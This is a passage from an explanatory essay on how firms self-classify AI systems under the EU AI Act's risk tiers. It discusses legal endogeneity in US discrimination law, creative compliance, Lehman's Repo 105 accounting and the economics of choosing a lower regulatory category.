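# How firms reshape AI risk rules through self-classification and compliance tools

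## What self-classification is and where AI rules rely on it

Self-classification is a firm's own decision about which legal risk category its product or activity falls into. Much recent law on artificial intelligence (AI) sorts systems into such categories and sets heavier duties for the riskier ones. Lawmakers often leave the sorting to the firm that will carry the duties. The largest such law is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024.

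For example, a software company might sell employers a program that reads incoming CVs. One version scores applicants against the job description and shows the recruiter a "top 5". Another only extracts degrees, skills and past jobs into a database that the recruiter can search. The company must meet the AI Act's strict requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight for the ranking version, but is exempt from nearly all of them for the database version. The company itself initially decides which set of rules applies, without any official inspecting the program before it is sold.

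Both versions come from worked examples in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, put out for comment in May 2026. The draft places the ranking tool in the strict category because recruiters rely mainly on its rankings, even though they can ignore the scores, and a low ranking could, for instance, shut out applicants with disabilities. It leaves the organising tool out of that category because the tool does a limited job and has no material effect on who gets selected. The Act calls the software company the *provider*, the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the employer the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

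### Who assigns the tier

Risk-tiered regulation imposes heavier duties on activities that could do more harm. Lawmakers define a few risk levels, or tiers, and write a set of duties for each. According to *Rebuilding the pyramid*, Gil Gasiola's 2025 article on the structure of the AI Act, a firm first checks whether its product meets the legal definition of an AI system. If it does, the firm finds the product's risk level, which determines the rules that apply. The definition covers plenty of harmless software, so a single set of duties for every AI system would have been disproportionate. A firm's duties therefore depend almost entirely on the level it assigns to its product.

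The firm, an outside body or a regulator can choose the tier. A firm that declares its own tier usually writes down its reasons and keeps them on file. An outside body certifies the tier after examining the product and the maker's documents. A regulator can also assign it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission designates the "very large" platforms that carry the heaviest duties, though it relies on user numbers that the platforms publish.

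Few regimes leave classification entirely to firms or entirely to public authorities. In the AI Act, legislators wrote the list of sensitive uses, and the provider decides whether its tool belongs on the list and whether an exemption applies. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can later overrule the provider. For AI inside products such as surgical robots, the classification depends partly on whether older product-safety law already requires a check by an outside body. A self-declared tier is therefore legally provisional, but whether it is provisional in practice depends on how often authorities check.

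Lawmakers have decent reasons for letting firms classify their own systems first. Prior review is expensive, and the European Commission estimates on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. An office that vetted every system would therefore spend most of its money on low-risk ones. Waiting for an agency would also delay every launch, and perhaps every substantial update. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that the member states' governance and conformity assessment frameworks were set up late. (A conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements before sale.) If official classification had been required before sale, some providers might have had to wait for offices that did not yet exist.

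Another reason for self-classification is that the firm has information the regulator needs. Classification under the AI Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines, so an agency would have to get it from the provider anyway. The Digital Omnibus took this a step further for AI in products. An AI component now has a safety function only if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that merely assists users or makes a service more efficient does not count. The legislators wanted a clearer test because they thought the old definition could cover too much. The new test is clearer, but it relies on the provider's own description.

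The weakness of self-classification is that the firm choosing the label also bears the burden of a high one. If the software company labels its CV tool high-risk, it has to document, test and monitor the tool to the Act's standard, and the employers who buy it take on duties as deployers, which makes the tool harder to sell. If the company labels it exempt, it has to write down its assessment, register the tool in an EU database and give authorities the assessment on request. As Gasiola points out, a mistake in either direction can harm the firm, because too low a level exposes it to liability and fines, and too high a level subjects it to stricter rules than necessary. But the burden of a high label is certain and begins before the first sale, while the consequences of a wrongly low one follow only if an authority checks the label, disagrees and acts. The applicants whom a bad ranking tool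 would reject have no part in the decision and may never learn that anyone made it.

### AI rules that rely on it

The AI Act relies on self-classification most openly, because a provider may declare that its system is not high-risk even when the list of sensitive uses includes it. New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

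The EU has separate rules and a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and developers again supply much of what the rules depend on. Under the code, a developer writes its own Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors, and who provides assurance, and must describe this arrangement in its framework. Several developers also publish safety frameworks outside any legal scheme that state which model capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards each level requires.

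*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They are campaigning for strict enforcement, so they are not neutral, but they seem right that developers supply the information.

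### The AI Act's categories and dates

The Commission presents the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which have different start dates, so the table gives that level two rows.

| Category | Example | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Ban | 2 February 2025 (a ninth ban, covering "nudification" apps, from 2 December 2026) |
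| High risk: listed uses (Annex III) | CV ranking; credit scoring | Strict requirements for providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products (Annex I) | Safety component of a surgical robot | Strict requirements alongside product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots; AI-generated images | Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 (some content generators already on sale, from 2 December 2026) |
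| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No mandatory requirements | None |

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its particular use is on the list, which the Commission can change only through a formal legal act. A listed system can still be exempt under Article 6(3). According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The organising version of the CV tool is exempt on this basis.

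Gasiola thinks the pyramid is misleading in two ways. It presents the duties to inform people as a level, although they run alongside the other levels and can also apply to high-risk systems. It also lacks a level for exempt systems, which should have their own because they carry small duties that minimal-risk software does not. A provider that relied on the pyramid alone could easily conclude that an exempt CV organiser carries no duties.

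The dates in the table reflect recent delays. The rules for Annex III systems were originally to apply from August 2026, and the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the product rules moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The main cause was a shortage of harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once they are officially referenced, those who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

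Providers therefore have more time but little guidance. The Commission's guidelines on classification were originally due by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out in May, and FPF's July timeline still lists the guidelines among the Commission's outstanding tasks. The final version will not settle how the Act should be read either, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

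### Error, evasion and changes of meaning

A provider can arrive at a label that the legislators would not have chosen for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

A firm may misread the rule. Suppose a tool that sorts CVs into folders also labels each application "useful" or "less useful". An engineer could see the labels as two more folders, but the European Commission counts them as a value judgement in its draft guidelines, which takes the tool outside the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. Clearer guidance would prevent most honest errors like this.

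Guidance does not stop a provider from evading the rules by marketing a system to recruiters as a ranking tool while describing it as a database in its paperwork. Inspections might catch this, and the Act lets market surveillance authorities re-examine a classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the requirements.

*Creative compliance*, a term from the scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Here the provider might split the ranking tool into modules that extract skills, compare them with the vacancy and arrange the recruiter's screen, then claim an exemption for each. Every statement in the file could be true. The Commission anticipated this tactic, though it probably did not foresee every such design. Under the draft, parts that jointly influence a decision about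 a person count as a single system, and adding a human sign-off is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category.

A shift in how people interpret the rule is harder to spot, because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. The Commission's draft exempts a tool that files CV data in a searchable database. It puts in the strict category a tool that searches job boards, professional sites and a recruitment agency's own CV databases for profiles matching the recruiter's criteria, and returns a shortlist. A recruiter who types "five years' experience, Python" into the searchable database and reads the top of the results page is using it in a way that falls between these examples, and I doubt that two lawyers would always classify it the same way.

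Suppose most vendors decide that what their tools do still counts as organising. Makers of compliance software build that answer into their questionnaires, and employers get used to treating the tools they buy as exempt. By the time an authority or a court has to decide the question, the industry's answer may look like the ordinary meaning of the words. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of *legal endogeneity* describes this process, in which the organisations that a law regulates help to shape its meaning.

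Whether firms' classifications only apply a rule or change it must depend partly on whether an outsider can check the label against something other than industry habit, such as a court ruling, a technical standard or an authority's decision in a similar case. The same company could fill in the same form in either situation. Without such a reference, the labels themselves become the best available evidence of what the rule means. For CV tools in the EU, as of December 2026, there is a non-binding draft, and the strict rules will not apply for another year.

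## How organisations' practices become the accepted meaning of a law

Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity by studying American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The theory treats law as "endogenous", meaning produced within the organisations it regulates, whereas lawyers usually treat a statute as something imposed on firms from outside and ask whether firms obey it.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. It does not specify what counts as discrimination in an ordinary promotion or dismissal, or require employers to create any particular office or procedure. Many employers nevertheless created grievance procedures, which let employees who feel wronged complain to someone inside the firm. By the end of the 1990s, federal judges were counting these procedures in the employer's favour.

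### From a vague statute to a standard response

A manager in 1970 who promoted people on personal impression could not know whether a judge would call the result discrimination. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman 1990) argued that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate even when race and sex were not involved, and that employers responded by giving non-union employees formal grievance procedures.

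A grievance procedure is a *symbolic structure*, which means a policy, office, form or procedure that signals compliance, whether or not it changes conduct. An employer may sincerely want to hear complaints, and some procedures do settle them fairly. But outsiders can see that a procedure exists far more easily than they can see how managers treat the people who use it, so the employer gets credit however those people are treated. Firms can therefore adopt the structure and leave daily practice alone, which sociologists call *decoupling*. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews research in which some employers appointed equal-opportunity officers without real authority, and some failed to notice when managers used disciplinary procedures to cover up discrimination.

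Firms rely mostly on personnel managers and employment lawyers to turn the statute into company practice. Under the statute, the question is whether an employer treated somebody worse because of race or sex. Personnel departments prefer to check procedures, such as whether the firm has a complaints channel and whether the supervisor followed the disciplinary steps. This can change the law's aim. Krieger and colleagues describe managers who recast anti-discrimination policy as "diversity", a category broad enough to include styles of dress as well as race, and who treated racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication. These professionals stood to gain, since employers pay for protection against lawsuits, and lawyers reassured their clients that the new structures would provide it.

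The procedures spread unevenly. Edelman found that larger employers, those close to the public sphere and those with a distinct personnel department felt the pressure more, which helped explain how quickly each kind of employer expanded employees' rights. This pattern is consistent with employers seeking legitimacy, but fear of litigation probably explains some of it, since large employers are also better targets for lawsuits. Adoption slowed but did not reverse when federal pressure for workplace equality eased after 1980, perhaps because an employer without a grievance procedure would by then have looked odd.

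In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger trace this whole process through equal-opportunity grievance procedures, which they call a "rational myth". Personnel professionals promoted the procedures as the sensible response to the law, and employers adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance. Judges then widened their idea of fair treatment to include them. Procedures that had begun as a gesture now lowered employers' legal risk, as the professionals had said they would, so even employers who cared nothing for appearances had a reason to adopt them.

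In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998), the US Supreme Court made a common personnel practice, having anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures, part of a legal defence. After these rulings, an employer could in some cases defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to complain. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman combines the studies into one account, in which employers' responses to civil rights law weaken its protections, preserve managers' discretion and change what judges accept as compliance.

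### How often judges took the structure as proof

Edelman claims that judges come to accept firms' box-ticking as what the law requires. To test this, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, taking every fiftieth from a list of some 51,000 district and appeals court opinions ordered by date. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges had treated 45 types of organisational structure, including anti-discrimination policies, employee handbooks and plans for choosing whom to lay off.

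The coders noted whether a judge mentioned a structure and whether the judge treated it as relevant to the claim of discrimination. They recorded *deference* only when the judge took the structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it was not. They did not record deference when a judge examined a procedure even briefly and found it adequate. Because this definition is so narrow, the count of deference is probably too low.

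In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court counted a dismissed employee's failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The judges also did not ask whether the hospital had really carried out layoffs, although he was the only person to lose his job. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the company's policy required the plaintiff to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and did not guarantee protection against retaliation. The judge acknowledged these gaps but still ruled for the company because "any reasonable policy will do".

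In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by contrast, the court checked how the company had used the rule it cited. A woman had lost a promotion, and the company blamed its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had overlooked the rule for many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her.

Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the 35 years. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the ruling depended on something that nobody can observe directly, especially an employer's motive. Judges deferred more often in cases about intentional discrimination than in cases about a hostile working environment, even though complaint procedures have an obvious legal bearing only on the latter. This makes sense if judges use procedures as a substitute for evidence of motive, since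 a multi-step evaluation form at least suggests that a decision was rational.

The averages that Krieger and colleagues report for the same sample give a rough estimate of how often judges examined the structures. Per opinion, judges deferred to 0.40 structures without examining them, examined and accepted 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20. They therefore deferred to about half of the structures and rejected nearly half of those they examined. Judges probably looked hardest where the plaintiff had given them reason to, so the unexamined structures would not necessarily have failed at the same rate. Still, the high rejection rate makes it hard to defend deferring to structures without examining them.

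Employers won outright in 590 of the opinions and employees in 232, with mixed results in the rest. Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred, even after controlling for the judge's political leaning, the year, the stage of the case, the legal theory and what the opinions disclosed about the plaintiff. The effect was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so sympathy for business is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest a partly psychological one, in which a familiar procedure brings fairness to mind and a busy judge does not stop to question the impression.

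The same result could also arise if judges who have already decided for the employer cite its handbook as a convenient justification. Statistics on finished opinions cannot show whether a policy influenced the decision or was only used to justify it. This matters less for the theory than it seems to, because in either case later lawyers read that having the policy was a good answer to the charge, and they advise their clients accordingly.

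Another limit is that the evidence probably understates the effect. Most discrimination charges never lead to a court opinion, and lawyers may turn away employees who skipped the internal complaints procedure because the lawyers expect to lose.

### Which structures changed who became a manager

In March 2011, when the Supreme Court heard a large sex discrimination suit against Wal-Mart, Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether a company that had a clear policy of equal treatment, but left decisions to its managers' subjective judgement, could still have harmed a class of women. A sociologist writing in Contexts' *Policies in Practice* answered that it could, and that researchers had found the conditions for such harm in many large organisations.

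A policy can help without guaranteeing anything, so it is useful to compare the effects of different structures. *Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes using federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and a survey of which programmes each employer had run. Some programmes assigned responsibility for diversity through a manager, a committee or a plan with goals. Others tried to reduce managers' bias through training or by rating managers on diversity. Mentoring and networking programmes aimed to help women and minority staff who were isolated at work. The outcomes were the shares of white women, black women and black men among managers.

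Making somebody responsible for results produced the broadest gains. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. Training and diversity ratings did least, although they worked better in workplaces where somebody had that responsibility. Krieger and colleagues, who rely on the study, add that agreements with the federal office that polices government contractors were effective when they set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. They also say that some of the most common programmes may have harmed minority groups.

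The data are observational, so they can't rule out that employers who appointed a diversity manager had already decided to change. The make-up of management is also only one sign of whether a firm discriminates. But following the same workplaces for three decades gives much better evidence than a firm's own description of its programmes, and the pattern fits other findings on decoupling. The programmes that worked gave a person or an agency something to check afterwards, while those that asked managers to attend sessions or reflect did little.

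Not all symbolic structures are empty, and Edelman's theory does not claim that they are. A judge would therefore be wrong to treat them alike. A court that gave an employer credit for a training course would be relying on one of the weakest programmes in the study, but it would have some grounds for crediting a plan with targets and a named person in charge. Legal endogeneity does the most damage when officials reward a common structure that is less effective than the alternatives.

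### When the regulator pushes back

In Edelman's account, firms mainly influence courts, and regulators play a minor part. Sharon Gilad replied in a 2014 article on the theory that firms and regulators make the meaning of a rule together. A regulator can look at how firms have applied a rule, tell them that it falls short and restate what it expects. Firms then adjust, and the regulator learns from them what is workable, so on this view an industry's first interpretation is open to revision.

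American harassment law offers an example of a regulator pushing back against hollow policies and failing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had published guidelines on what makes a harassment policy effective. An employee should be able to complain to someone other than her harasser, and the employer should promise that she will not face retaliation for complaining. The plaintiff in *Leopold v. Baccarat* cited these guidelines and showed that her employer's policy met neither condition. The judge dismissed the guidelines as non-binding and gave more weight to the employer's policy.

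Gilad and Edelman may disagree less than it appears, because they studied different relationships. A supervisor who deals with the same firms every year can send them away to improve their practices, but a judge usually deals with an employer only once, through the papers that the two sides file, and cannot do this. How well a regulator can maintain its own interpretation of a law therefore depends on whether it deals with firms repeatedly, whether it can penalise those that ignore it, and whether the courts support it.

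The EU's AI Act combines elements of both arrangements. Market surveillance authorities can penalise a wrong classification, which gives them much more leverage than the American agency's guidelines provided. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a provider that disliked them could argue much as Baccarat did. The call for comments on the draft also gave firms an open way to influence how the Act is interpreted. Commenting is legitimate, but larger providers have more staff to do it and will have more developed practices to present as reasonable.

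### What responsible-AI staff report

Technology companies have been building structures of this kind for AI since about 2018, in many cases before any AI-specific law applied to them. They publish principles, hire "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" staff, and test and document their models. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from inside and also have an employer in it.)

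The structures have spread. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested their systems for fairness, meaning whether a system gives systematically different results for different groups. Those who had often started after a public scandal or a chance conversation. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs, regular procedures and standard documentation. At some firms, the quality of a person's documentation counts towards their performance targets. Regulation seems to have contributed. Practitioners in Europe often trace their awareness to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared concerns.

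Firms' conduct has changed less clearly. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, firms tended to signal commitment by formally requiring fairness testing, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes CV tools, which fall under human resources. Practitioners also worried that documentation would become a compliance exercise and no longer prompt people to think. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators put substantive accountability ahead of procedure, which is close to what the diversity research would suggest.

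*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They often got a review step into the release process or a template into general use. They had much less success in changing products, because they had no authority over product teams, depended on support from senior managers, and raised concerns that clashed with launch dates. Potential harms that nobody had yet seen were also hard to explain to a team under deadline.

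Staff in this position learned that a product team would listen if an ethical problem was also a legal risk or a product defect, so they described problems in those terms. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics", a narrow programme with little room for other concerns. Although these staff were trying to reform their companies, they turned a broad aim into a list of things the firm can administer, as Edelman says personnel managers do. Ari Waldman has made a similar argument about privacy professionals. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews suggest that the law can also help these staff, since people with no power of their own gained some by citing it.

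Almost all of this evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do, and they may also be more disappointed. No study in this literature has followed several hundred AI products for years and compared what happened to the people affected, which would be the equivalent of Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's work on diversity programmes. The studies support the early steps of Edelman's sequence, where firms build structures and professionals translate the rules, but they cannot show how courts or authorities will interpret the result.

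### What would show that an AI rule had changed this way

To show that firms' practice has changed a rule's meaning, an observer would need evidence from several points in the sequence and would have to rule out a more ordinary explanation at each. A widespread practice that favours firms is not enough, because firms may have understood the rule correctly, or they may be breaking it and nobody has checked. The table applies this test to the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision.

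| What to look for | For the CV tools | Ordinary explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording, with the possible readings on record early | Lawyers differ over whether a sorted, searchable database "materially influences" hiring | The wording was clear and providers ignored it |
| A shared answer that no rule demands | Unconnected providers justify the exemption with the same reasoning | They all copied the Commission's examples |
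| Officials who rely on that answer | An authority accepts the written assessment and does not test the tool | The authority tested the tool and agreed |
| Results that depend on the answer | Of two similar tools, the one with the usual justification keeps its exemption | Recruiters use the two tools differently |

No American employment statute required a grievance procedure, but the AI Act requires a provider who claims the exemption to document its assessment. The document's existence is therefore not evidence of endogeneity. The test for endogeneity depends on the document's content and on whether officials come to judge it by comparison with other providers' documents instead of by the tool's effects on applicants.

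Researchers could adapt the method of the 2011 study almost directly. For each decision by an authority or court, they would record whether the official mentioned the provider's assessment, treated it as relevant, and inferred from it that the tool was exempt without examining the assessment itself. They would need enough decisions that give reasons, which they will not have if authorities settle most cases informally. They could also use the EU database of exempt systems to see whether providers' descriptions grow more alike and whether the range of tools they call exempt widens, though not why.

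The firms' reading would also have to be in general use before officials adopted it, which makes early evidence valuable. The Commission's draft of May 2026 shows where officials drew the line between organising and ranking CVs before the duties applied, so later decisions can be compared with it. If the line moves, researchers would still have to show that the change came from industry practice rather than from better evidence about the tools or an openly argued change of policy. A firm's practice can also become official through technical standards, which industry experts help to write and which leave a different set of records.

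This process will be slow. The Supreme Court's harassment rulings came 34 years after the Civil Rights Act, and the strict duties for CV tools have yet to begin. Evidence against the theory could come sooner if an authority reviewed a batch of near-identical exemption assessments, tested the tools they cover and withdrew a good share of the exemptions. The industry's reading of the law would then have faced the kind of scrutiny that half of the structures in the American sample escaped.

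## Creative compliance and the incentive to choose a lower category

An industry's shared reading of a rule develops from individual firms' decisions, and cost can influence each of them. *Strategic classification* means choosing a category, or shaping a product or its description to fit one, because of the duties that category carries. Sometimes a firm does this by lying on a form. Creative compliance is harder for regulators to address because the firm can argue that it followed the rule.

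McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, compares creative compliance with other responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, complain and pay, or hide the money. Those who can afford lawyers may instead rearrange their affairs so that the tax no longer applies, and call the result "perfectly legal". McBarnet interviewed lawyers, accountants and regulators about tax avoidance in Britain and Australia, and studied company accounts with Whelan. She thinks the practice depends both on the room for argument that any law leaves and on firms that see the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy to respect. Their advisers search the law for gaps, exemptions and exact definitions, then design transactions to fit.

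### Why neither precise rules nor broad principles end it

When a rule is precise, firms can see exactly how to stay outside it. British employers paid national insurance, a payroll charge, on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to commodities traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was not traded on one and which staff could sell for cash just as quickly.

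British accounting rules had the same weakness. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in the group's accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board. In the 1980s, parents avoided this definition by setting up "orphan subsidiaries". The parent and its bank would each own half of the shares and appoint half of the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent controlled every decision without meeting either test, so it could keep a risky, heavily indebted venture out of its accounts.

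Parliament replaced the definition in 1989 with a broader one, which covered any company in which the parent had a participating interest and over which it actually exercised dominance. Legislators refused to define these terms further, so that advisers would not have new wording to exploit. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two firms each took half and claimed that neither was in control, so the venture's debts appeared in neither firm's accounts.

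A principle also tends to turn back into rules, because firms reasonably ask what it means for them. Britain's Accounting Standards Board spent nine years and four drafts on a standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions. Firms demanded guidance, and some then read its detailed examples as rules. Judges can produce the same effect. In the *Ramsay* tax case they rejected a circular set of deals, observing that it was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. The designers of later schemes spread the deals over more time and recorded a business purpose in the minutes. The European Commission's worked examples of CV tools could similarly help honest providers while also showing designers where the boundary between categories lies.

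Regulators are often reluctant to use broad powers. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, set up in 1991, could reject accounts that followed the rules but were not "true and fair". By 2001 it had never used this power against creative compliance and had invoked the substance standard only once, against a small company. One regulator told McBarnet and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard", so an untested power could be more useful as a threat. Firms also complain that vague principles let officials decide afterwards what was forbidden, and McBarnet accepts that this uncertainty is a legitimate concern.

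Her evidence comes from cases and interviews, so it helps explain how firms continue the practice each time the rules are redrafted, but it is less useful for measuring how common the practice is. She concludes that firms' attitude to the law must also change, though she admits this is difficult.

### Repo 105, step by step

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, went to great lengths to obtain a favourable classification. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, used the bank's emails, accounts and staff interviews to reconstruct how it did this.

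From mid-2007, investors wanted investment banks to reduce their leverage, roughly the ratio of their assets to their own capital. Lehman held property and loans that it could not sell without large losses. It also borrowed routinely through *repos*, in which a bank exchanges securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for the same amount plus interest. A repo is a loan, so both the securities and the debt normally stay on the bank's balance sheet.

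An American accounting standard, SFAS 140, allowed a bank to record a sale instead if it had given up control of the securities. According to the standard's explanatory text, a bank that received cash worth about 98% of the securities' value normally kept control, because it could afford to buy replacements. Lehman reasoned that a bank receiving noticeably less had given up control. For every $100 it wanted to borrow, it did the following:

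1. Lehman's London arm handed over bonds worth at least $105, where an ordinary repo needed about $102.
2. Lehman recorded a sale. The $105 of bonds left its balance sheet, and in their place it recorded $100 in cash and a $5 asset for the right to buy the bonds back cheaply. It recorded no debt.
3. It used the $100 to pay off other debts, so its reported assets and debts were both $100 lower. After an ordinary repo, this step would only have exchanged one debt for another.
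4. The quarter ended, and these were the figures that Lehman published.
5. Some seven to ten days after the original deal, Lehman borrowed the money to repay the cash with interest and put the bonds back on its books.

Lehman needed its London arm because the standard also required a true sale in law. It could not find an American law firm to confirm this, but the London firm Linklaters had given such an opinion under English law, so American parts of the bank sent their bonds to London first. There was no suggestion that Linklaters had acted against UK law, according to ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*.

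Lehman removed $38.6 billion, $49.1 billion and $50.4 billion from its balance sheet in this way at three successive quarter-ends from November 2007. In the last of these quarters, it reported net leverage of 12.1, which would have been 13.9 without the deals. A change of 0.1 was usually material, according to its auditor's papers. The deals also cost more than ordinary repos with largely the same counterparties, and staff acknowledged that the deals were mainly meant to meet balance-sheet targets.

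Valukas left open whether Lehman had met the accounting standard. He found enough evidence to support legal claims because Lehman had never disclosed the practice and had told investors that it treated repos as borrowing. So even if the label was defensible, the accounts as a whole could still be misleading. McBarnet also found that creative compliance and ordinary non-compliance can overlap.

### When the lower category pays

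*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways firms might reduce their duties under the AI Act while keeping to its letter. A developer of a tool for schools might present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. A provider might describe its system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer who uses it more widely takes on the provider's duties. There was little documentation of firms doing this when the paper was written, and it relies partly on precedents from other fields. It lists only moves that make economic sense for the firm, and uses a small model to show when they do.

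Let C be the compliance cost that the firm saves by choosing the lower category, p the chance that an authority inspects the system, q the chance that it then rejects the firm's reading, and F the fine. The expected sanction is p × q × F. A firm that cares only about average costs gains from the lower category when

C > p × q × F.

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs €40,000 and the fine is €1 million. The AI Act sets maximum fines and leaves the amount to the authority. If an inspector would certainly reject the firm's reading (q = 1), choosing the lower category is cheaper on average when the chance of inspection is below 4%. If the rule is unclear enough that an inspector would reject the reading only one time in four (q = 0.25), the threshold rises to 16%. Ambiguity therefore reduces the expected sanction as much as cutting the fine to €250,000 under a clear rule would.

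Under the AI Act, q can easily fall below 1. The Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the provider or deployer, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

Estimates of C vary mainly because firms differ in what they already have in place. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2021) put the cost of a new quality management system, which providers of high-risk AI must have, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only a firm without such a system pays the full amount. European Commission staff left this cost out of their own estimate because they thought most AI companies already had a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The table shows the chance of inspection below which a firm can expect to save money by choosing the lower category, assuming a €1 million fine and excluding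 yearly maintenance.

| Compliance cost saved | Rule is clear (q = 1) | Rule is ambiguous (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (illustrative) | 4% | 16% |
| €193,000 (new quality system, low estimate) | 19% | 77% |
| €330,000 (new quality system, high estimate) | 33% | Pays even if inspection is certain |

A start-up and an established maker of medical devices could therefore have quite different incentives to put the same software in a lower category. The start-up's cost per product would fall if it later sold other high-risk systems, because it would need to build the quality system only once.

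Firms can also spend money to lower their expected fine. If the chance of inspection is 10%, a legal opinion that cuts q from 1 to 0.25 reduces the expected fine from €100,000 to €25,000, so it is worth up to €75,000 to the firm. It may also reduce F, because a firm that loses an argument about the law usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud. Lehman set internal limits on its Repo 105 deals, and Valukas thought the limits made sense only as a way to avoid attracting attention, which would keep p low.

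Drafting style also affects q. Under a precise rule, q is close to zero for a design just outside the line. A broad principle raises q for that design but leaves it uncertain for many others, including some that belong in the lower category. A cautious firm might respond by choosing the higher category, so uncertainty can discourage firms from choosing the lower category as well as encourage them to.

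### Why some firms do more than the law requires

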